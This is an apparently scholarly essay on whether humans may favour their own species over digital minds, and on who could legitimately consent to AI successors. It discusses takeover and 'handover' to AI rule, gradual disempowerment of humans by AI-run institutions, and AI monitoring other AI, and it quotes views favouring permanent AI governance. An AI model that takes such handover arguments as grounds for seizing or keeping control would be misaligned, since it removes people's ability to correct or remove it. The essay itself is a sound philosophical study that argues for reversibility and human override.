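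*Moral Status, Luck, and Modal Capacities* (2021) argues that people's intuitions support Kagan's ranking of humans above animals less than they first appear to. Singer replied to Kagan that he had misconstrued both Singer's argument and the principle of equal consideration. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* uses a different argument from Kagan's to defend his claim that someone can accept speciesism without being prejudiced. The claim seems right, because a belief can be false without being a prejudice. A prejudiced person usually hasn't examined her belief, or won't listen to reasons against it. Williams examined his own belief in detail and was prepared to say what could be wrong with it.

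### The brother on the pier

Loyalty to family is more familiar. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, imagine that two strangers are drowning on one side of a pier and your brother on the other, and you can reach only one side in time. Most people think you may save your brother. But if the man on his own were a stranger of your race, and the other two were not of your race, that would not justify saving him and leaving them to drown.

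One explanation is that a relationship with a brother is valuable for its own sake, and sharing a race isn't. Anyone who wants to treat humanity like a family therefore has to find something similarly valuable about it. Pugh and colleagues suggest humans' shared history of developing the capacities that separate them from other animals. They present this as a sketch, and note that Samuel Scheffler, whose account of valuable relationships they draw on, doubts that the account applies to humanity.

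They test how much this loyalty could justify by imagining two fires. In the first, a permanently unconscious human is trapped in one room and a benevolent alien with all the capacities of a person in another. They think you must save the alien. In the second, the human is a person too, and they find it at least plausible that you may save the human. On their view, loyalty to humanity gives people reasons only after they have met their stricter duties to all persons. They also cite McMahan's view that, even if belonging to the human species had this sort of value, it would justify doing only slightly more for humans.

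If being human added a tenth to the weight of a person's interests, you could save ten humans rather than ten digital persons, since 10 × 1.1 is 11, but you would have to save twelve digital persons rather than ten humans. If engineers could easily copy digital persons, a preference this weak would hardly ever affect what people should do. Williams would presumably want a stronger one. The family comparison doesn't settle how strong the preference should be, and many people would save one brother over five strangers.

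Even strong loyalty has limits. You may save your drowning brother before a stranger, but you may not take the stranger's life jacket and give it to your brother. A judge may not acquit a defendant because he is her brother. Similarly, humans might be entitled to look after one another first, but they would not be entitled to keep conscious machines in misery for human convenience.

Families also adopt children, and people might come to owe some of this loyalty to digital minds that had shared their history for centuries.

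### Three claims

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses the quarrel between Page and Musk. He had thought that nothing could reconcile their values, but found that his own side depended on which future he imagined. He would side with Page if machines with hopes and dreams of their own settled the galaxy, made art and remembered humans fondly. He would side with Musk if an unconscious machine killed everyone and turned the galaxy, including all records of human history, into paperclips.

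Alexander would be more willing to accept successors that were conscious, were clearly separate individuals, and cared about art, science and philosophy. None of these conditions depends on species. But he would still have reservations about successors that met all of them. He imagines that scientists detect a fleet of advanced aliens coming to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources, and that people have a clever way to stop it. He bets that even Page would want to use it. He doesn't think this would be speciesist, just as it wasn't racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out. Whatever their other merits, the aliens would be violating basic rights to life, liberty and property. He says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it didn't happen by force.

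This is convincing, but it has little to do with preferring humans, since the same rights would protect peaceful digital minds against a human attack. Someone who claims to be on humanity's side might mean any of these:

1. Humans may favour their own survival.
2. Humans may deny that AI has moral status.
3. Humans may stop better beings from existing.

Humans have a strong case for favouring their own survival. Their rights support it when someone is trying to kill them, and loyalty can support it even without such a threat. A couple may leave their house to their daughter even if a stranger would enjoy it more, and a generation may leave the Earth to its children for a similar reason. According to a news report that Alexander quotes, Musk told Page that yes, he was "pro-human", which commits him only to the view that humans may favour their own survival.

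Even if loyalty to humans is justified, it doesn't follow that humans may deny AI moral status. You can save your brother first and still think it terrible that two strangers drowned. A machine's moral status depends on what the machine is like, especially whether it is conscious, and our love for humans is no evidence about that. If machines had no interests, people would need no special loyalty to justify putting themselves first, just as they need none to put themselves ahead of tractors. Williams and Grau don't use their arguments to deny other beings moral status. Williams counts concern for animals as part of being humane, and Grau allows that a non-human animal could sometimes have a moral status equal to or higher than a human's.

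Stopping better beings from existing could mean declining to build them, preventing other people from building them, or destroying them once they exist. Declining is the easiest to justify, because it wrongs nobody who exists, and loyalty gives people a reason to spend their resources on their own descendants. Someone who agrees with Shiller will still see declining as a huge missed opportunity. A modest loyalty might not outweigh that loss if the beings would have been vastly better off than humans.

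Preferring humans is not enough to justify stopping others from building superior machines. A couple may spend their savings on their daughter instead of on their neighbours' fertility treatment, but they may not stop the neighbours from having children just because those children would be cleverer than their daughter and get the jobs she wanted. They would have a much better case for interfering if the neighbours were putting the family in danger. Similarly, people who want to ban the building of superior machines can point to the danger of losing their lives or their say in how they are governed. Those are good reasons if the danger is real, and they don't depend on thinking that humans matter more than machines.

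If conscious, peaceful machines already exist, destroying them would be like drowning a stranger. People could justify it as self-defence if the machines attacked them and nothing milder would work, but not by saying that they prefer humans the way they prefer their own family.

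## Who may decide, and could humans live beside more capable minds?

A dentist who pulls a sleeping patient's tooth without asking has wronged him, even if the tooth would have caused trouble later. A decision is *legitimate* when the people making it have the right to make it, and even a good decision can be illegitimate. So even someone who believes artificial successors would live far better than humans has to say who would be entitled to hand the world to them.

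### Whose consent?

An adult who wants to change her own brain needs little more than her own consent. Replacing humanity would affect everyone alive, and many people would refuse. Supporters of an AI takeover are probably a small minority. Torres (2026) goes further in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, claiming that about 8.3 billion of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people don't want a superintelligent AI, or any other digital posthumans, to take over. That can't be quite right, because some of the Americans and Chinese surveyed about human extinction said it would be good, and even one percent of the world's population is 83 million people.

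People who don't exist yet would live with the result longest, and nobody can ask them. Parents also decide a great deal for children too young to ask, but good parents try to raise children who can later decide for themselves. An irreversible choice by one generation would prevent all later ones from deciding the matter for themselves.

A few companies may act before anyone else has decided anything. Torres quotes Sam Altman as saying that if he weren't "in on this", he would want to know why these people get to decide what happens to him. Someone who uses a company's chatbot to write a letter has not agreed to let its later products run the world. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026) recalls that the passengers on Flight 93, one of the planes hijacked on 11 September 2001, voted before they fought back. It calls on American voters and their representatives to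 take control of AI from the companies in the same spirit. That would be more legitimate than leaving the companies to decide, because voters can dismiss a government. But Americans make up only about 4 percent of the world's population, so their vote would not be humanity's consent.

### Nine million against one million

The table compares three ways an imaginary country of ten million people could decide on a change that nine million of them want and one million don't. The change might be a brain implant, a permanent AI government, or an end to having children so that machines can inherit the country.

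| Rule | Brain implants | AI government | Making way for machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person chooses | Nine million have them | No answer, since everyone lives under the same laws | One million go on having children |
| The majority decides, but minorities keep basic rights | The majority may reorganise public life, but not shut out the rest | AI governs everyone, within limits | The majority may leave its own land to machines, but the others may still have children |
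| Reversible steps come first | Removable implants before permanent ones | A trial that voters can end | Smaller families, with enough people left to recover |

Individual choice works best for changes people make to their own bodies, although those who refuse may come under pressure to follow. It also makes peaceful replacement very hard, because humanity would end only if practically everyone agreed and kept agreeing. If a million people refused and had three children per couple, their numbers would grow by half in each generation and pass ten million after six generations.

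Having an implant is a private choice, but building a superintelligent machine puts other people at risk too, so a company can't defend it by appealing to individual freedom alone.

Some decisions have to be collective, and a majority vote is usually the fairest way to make them. But the majority has no right to stop the minority from having children or to take away their livelihoods. A vote for permanent AI government is a harder case. Losers accept an election partly because they may win the next one, and here there would be no next one. After 80 years, hardly anyone under the AI's rule would have voted for it. The minority's rights would also depend on machines it had voted against.

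A presumption in favour of reversible steps deals with this better, because it gives later people a say. Anyone who wanted to do something irreversible would have to show why a reversible step wouldn't do. The Mexican-born philosopher Carlos Javier Alonso, in El Español's *El filósofo Carlos Javier Alonso reflexiona sobre el futuro de la especie* (2026), worries about humanity crossing a threshold from which it cannot return. He denies that this is inevitable, and says people must consciously decide whether to cross or whether some boundaries are worth preserving.

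Waiting can also do irreversible harm, as when a woman of 85 dies the year before a treatment for ageing arrives. So the presumption should give way when a treatment benefits the people who choose it and endangers nobody else. Scott Alexander, in a letter that Torres quotes, objects to banning smarter-than-human AI forever because this would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Unlike extinction, though, a ban is reversible, since a later parliament could repeal it.

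The three rules suit different decisions, and a sensible society would probably use all of them. None lets the nine million end humanity on behalf of the other million. If those million people stay, they will need a way to live alongside whatever the rest have built or become.

### Would anyone keep a useless species?

Torres calls the hope that humans and posthumans could share a world the *coexistence view*, and thinks it is totally implausible. Posthumans would do science, business and politics much better than humans could, which is why their supporters want them. Humans would then contribute nothing, yet still use land and energy that posthumans could put to what they saw as better use. Torres sees no reason why posthumans, once in charge, would keep humans around.

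Torres is too quick to conclude that humans would obviously die out, because the argument assumes that the powerful keep only what is useful to them. People spend a great deal on their retired parents, ruined abbeys and whales. They also kept some horses after tractors took over ploughing, but far fewer than before, and the owners decide how many there will be. Humans might also survive only in whatever numbers the posthumans liked, which is still a worrying prospect.

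### When institutions stop needing people

Humans could also lose their place without anyone deciding that they should. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this might happen even if no AI ever tried to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. People influence large systems such as the economy, culture and the state, which in turn give people much of what they want.
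2. This happens partly because people steer the systems on purpose, for example by voting, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a rich industry buys political influence.
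6. If all the systems drift away from human interests together, people may become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the United States, and for over a century about 60 percent of the country's output has gone to pay for labour. Businesses make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by working. If AI does the work, wages will no longer tie what businesses make to what people want. This can happen even if no company wants it, because a firm that insists on human approval for every decision will lose customers to a rival whose AI decides in a second.

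Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* from *absolute* disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever but direct a shrinking share of what happens. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities, even though entertainment may be almost free.

Governments depend on people as well. Suppose a government raises 80 of every 100 pounds of its revenue by taxing people's work. A general strike would ruin it, so it has to listen to them. If it later raises 98 of every 100 pounds by taxing AI companies, a strike costs it at most 2. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to *rentier states*, which are funded by oil or similar income and can be less responsive to their citizens. Governments also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated army might not refuse.

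The comparison with oil isn't conclusive. Norway found oil in 1969 and is still a democracy, probably because it was one already. But it also still taxes its workers and needs Norwegians to serve in its police and army.

Culture might change in a similar way. A belief that ruined every community that held it used to disappear along with those communities. If AI systems could write, spread and respond to ideas among themselves, such a belief could keep spreading even if no healthy people were left to hold it.

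Kulveit and colleagues argue that one obvious remedy, taxing the machines and paying everyone an income, would move the problem from the economy to the state. When citizens depend on the government for their income, power shifts from them to the government. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks functional obsolescence would be harmless as long as people shared the proceeds, because being useful is part of what has let people insist on a share.

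In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that people in this story hardly resist. All the feedback in it makes matters worse, whereas real societies also react against changes they dislike, and react to changes they only expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička thinks that expecting extremely powerful AI could similarly cause an upheaval before such AI arrived. Borrowing an image from Roland's *War and Technology*, he says that technology opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it.

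The possibility of resistance makes the outcome less certain, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider it. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and think a state with advanced AI could predict protests and stop them before they had any effect. Jedlička may be right about the early years and Kulveit and colleagues about the later ones. A strike works while employers still need workers, so people who want to keep their influence have good reason to act before they become obsolete.

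### Property, values and divided power

People who no longer work could still own shares in the companies that own the machines, and if everyone did, people would grow richer as the economy grew. Against this, Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who had a strong position before the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. The example is more encouraging than it sounds, because many aristocratic families kept their estates after losing their political dominance. The new factory owners needed courts that protected property, and the same courts protected the old landowners. Humans might be similarly protected if machines owned property under the same laws. But if machines could trade safely among themselves without those laws, humans would keep their property only as long as the machines chose to let them.

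In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom suggest creating that willingness from the start. Under their proposal, most digital minds would have good lives, want to uphold the rights of humans and animals, and design later generations to want the same. Such minds would answer Torres because they would have a reason to keep humans even if humans weren't useful. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people already protect groups who are expensive to support, including elderly people, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. The rhino example is only partly reassuring, since one of the two subspecies is nearly extinct.

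Habermas would probably ask whether a mind has really agreed to an arrangement if its makers chose its opinions. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between designing a digital mind and designing a child. If parents do nothing, chance settles their child's genes, but programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. And a designed child may have deeper wishes that conflict with the ones her parents chose, while engineers might be able to build a digital mind without such conflicts.

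Programmers must choose what artificial minds want because there is no default, but that doesn't entitle them to choose whatever suits them. Making a mind that loved being a slave would be disturbing even though the mind would have no inner conflict. Making one that wants to respect other people's rights is different, because parents try to teach their children the same thing and nobody thinks this wrongs the children. So the proposal seems acceptable if the minds have decent rights of their own, but much less acceptable if humans keep every privilege.

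Giving each machine good values may not be enough to protect people. Kulveit and colleagues warn that each AI system could do what its owner asked while society as a whole drifted away from what people need. For example, a thousand honest programs, each buying land for a different client, might together push the price beyond what families could pay.

People could also try to keep any single company, government or machine from controlling everything. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi attributes to Boaz Barak a version of this idea in which humans stay in charge and use AI to monitor AI, so that trustworthy systems remain strong enough to hold dangerous ones in check. That would require limiting how fast AI advances, and thezvi notes that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce such a limit.

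Dividing power protects the weak only if someone who holds some of it has a reason to take their side. Two empires that balance each other may still divide up a third country between them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander describes a case where the president, the speaker of the legislature and the military chiefs must all approve any order to an army of robots. They could agree to rule together. Alexander thinks democracy survives today because a would-be tyrant needs workers and soldiers, many of whom believe in democracy. He would therefore make AI soldiers loyal to democracy rather than to any person or group.

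Property, good values and divided power each fail in different circumstances, so relying on all three is safer than relying on any one. They are also much easier to set up while humans are still in charge.

### Enough for both

Shulman and Bostrom give a reason to seek an agreement. They expect that engineers could eventually make *super-beneficiaries*, beings who get far more well-being from the same resources than any human does. Such beings might need fewer resources to live, think thousands of times faster, or feel more intense pleasure. They could also copy themselves quickly.

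Familiar ideas of fairness could then be disastrous for humans. Suppose a government has 1,000 billion pounds a year to share equally among 10 billion people. Each person receives 100 pounds and needs 50 to live. If 90 billion digital minds join them, each share falls to 10 pounds, which is plenty for a mind that needs only 1 but not enough for a human. Equal votes would cause similar trouble, because the digital minds would have a large majority and could decide who owned what.

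*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Shulman and Bostrom confuse how efficient each mind is with how many minds there are. They define super-beneficiaries as individuals who are better than any human at turning resources into well-being, but then count the ease of making many digital minds as a reason to expect super-beneficiaries. The distinction matters because, if the difficulty comes only from numbers, rules about copying can deal with it without discriminating against machines. Shulman and Bostrom imagine humans who could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Any society would limit how often people did this. If people could duplicate themselves, someone who made nine copies might have to share her one vote with them.

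Such rules wouldn't remove all the tension, since some digital minds might still gain far more from each unit of energy than humans could. But Shulman and Bostrom argue that both groups could do very well, and compare three policies:

- humans get all the resources;
- super-beneficiaries get all of them;
- super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent and humans get 0.01 percent.

For someone who cares only about total well-being, the shared policy is about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find it at least 90 percent as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger.

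In the earlier example, the Earth could support ten billion humans with a score of 60 each or a hundred billion artificial beings with a score of 90 each. Letting humans keep a tenth of the resources would reduce the total score by only about 9 percent. There would be one billion humans and ninety billion artificial beings, for a total of 60 billion plus 8,100 billion, or 8,160 billion, compared with 9,000 billion if the artificial beings had everything.

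Sharing looks even better to anyone who is cautious about risk, because the successors may turn out not to be conscious. If we again use the square roots of the totals, keeping everything for humans is best when the chance that the successors are conscious is below about 20 percent, giving the successors everything is best when that chance is above about 63 percent, and sharing is best in between.

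The example also shows how much Shulman and Bostrom rely on growth. With no growth, a tenth of the resources supports only a tenth as many people, so most families would need to have fewer children for several generations. A share of 0.01 percent would support one million people. For that share to equal everything humans have now, total resources would have to grow ten thousandfold. Such growth might be possible for a civilisation that spread into space, but it would be reckless for humans to accept so small a share before it had happened.

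Even if sparing humans takes only a small share of resources, nothing guarantees that anyone will keep setting that share aside. Shulman and Bostrom admit that it is easier to describe a future in which both groups flourish than to stop one from trampling on the other later. Torres's question therefore remains, but it becomes easier to answer, because giving up one part in ten thousand of all resources would require only a little generosity, far less than giving up half.

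### Comfortable but not in charge

Benevolent machines might look after people very well and still leave them no say in where society was going. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) recounts a conversation in San Francisco with a man building AI at one of the big companies. He expected an AI to rule humanity permanently and hoped it would be kind. He would have preferred a different outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and he thought being ruled by a kind AI was much better than everyone dying.

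Ruxandra Teslo says that many people there regard such a handover as one of the better outcomes. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean afterwards, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also has yet to hear a satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another. It is unclear how many people at AI companies share the man's view. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Jan Leike denies that there is a silent consensus in favour of handover. But thezvi also thinks that every alternative is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI at all.

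Alexander defends handing control to AI in Astral Codex Ten. He opposes successionists who would let AI override human interests, but thinks AI in positions of control might serve those interests well. He regards the state as a service provider meant to help individuals achieve their own goals. He argues that people would let robots collect the rubbish if they did it more safely and cleanly than humans, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently.

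Rubbish collection is a poor comparison for government, because a town can dismiss its contractor and nearly everyone agrees about what the service is for. Governments also have to settle disagreements about aims, such as whether a country should have more hospitals or longer holidays. A more intelligent ruler could predict the effects of each choice, but the right answer would still depend partly on what the citizens wanted.

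Alexander argues more convincingly that human rulers with robot armies could be far worse than a trustworthy AI. In one arrangement he describes, an AI that never lies and has no ambitions of its own runs for president against human politicians. In another, every citizen has a personal AI delegate that learns her opinions, negotiates with everyone else's delegates and votes on her behalf, though she can always overrule it. In the most extreme version, which Teslo quotes, people satisfied that an AI shared their values would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

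Citizens who elect a machine and can vote it out still govern themselves, just as they do when they elect a lawyer. Machine delegates might even give people more influence than they have now. But people would give up control if they let an AI arrange the world as it saw fit and had no way to overrule it. A woman who lets an adviser manage her savings stays in control as long as she can overrule him, even if she never does. If she permanently signed over her own money and her grandchildren's, neither she nor they would be in control, however well he invested it. Alexander feared that a ban on superintelligence would keep humanity in permanent childhood, but being looked after for ever by a wiser being sounds at least as much like childhood.

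Someone who thinks only happiness matters may see little loss in this. A single vote almost never decides an election, so daily life might feel much the same. But citizens together can remove a bad government, and after a permanent handover they could not remove an AI they had misjudged. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that an AI was benevolent, which makes the power to remove it more valuable. If the only alternative were extinction, the man she met would be right to prefer handover. But companies and governments are still making the choices that could leave humanity with only those two options.

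A handover that people could reverse would meet much of Teslo's objection. An AI that was loyal to democracy would leave office after losing an election. People would also need to keep enough skill to take over from it, because voting to take back power would be little use if nobody remembered how to run a power station.
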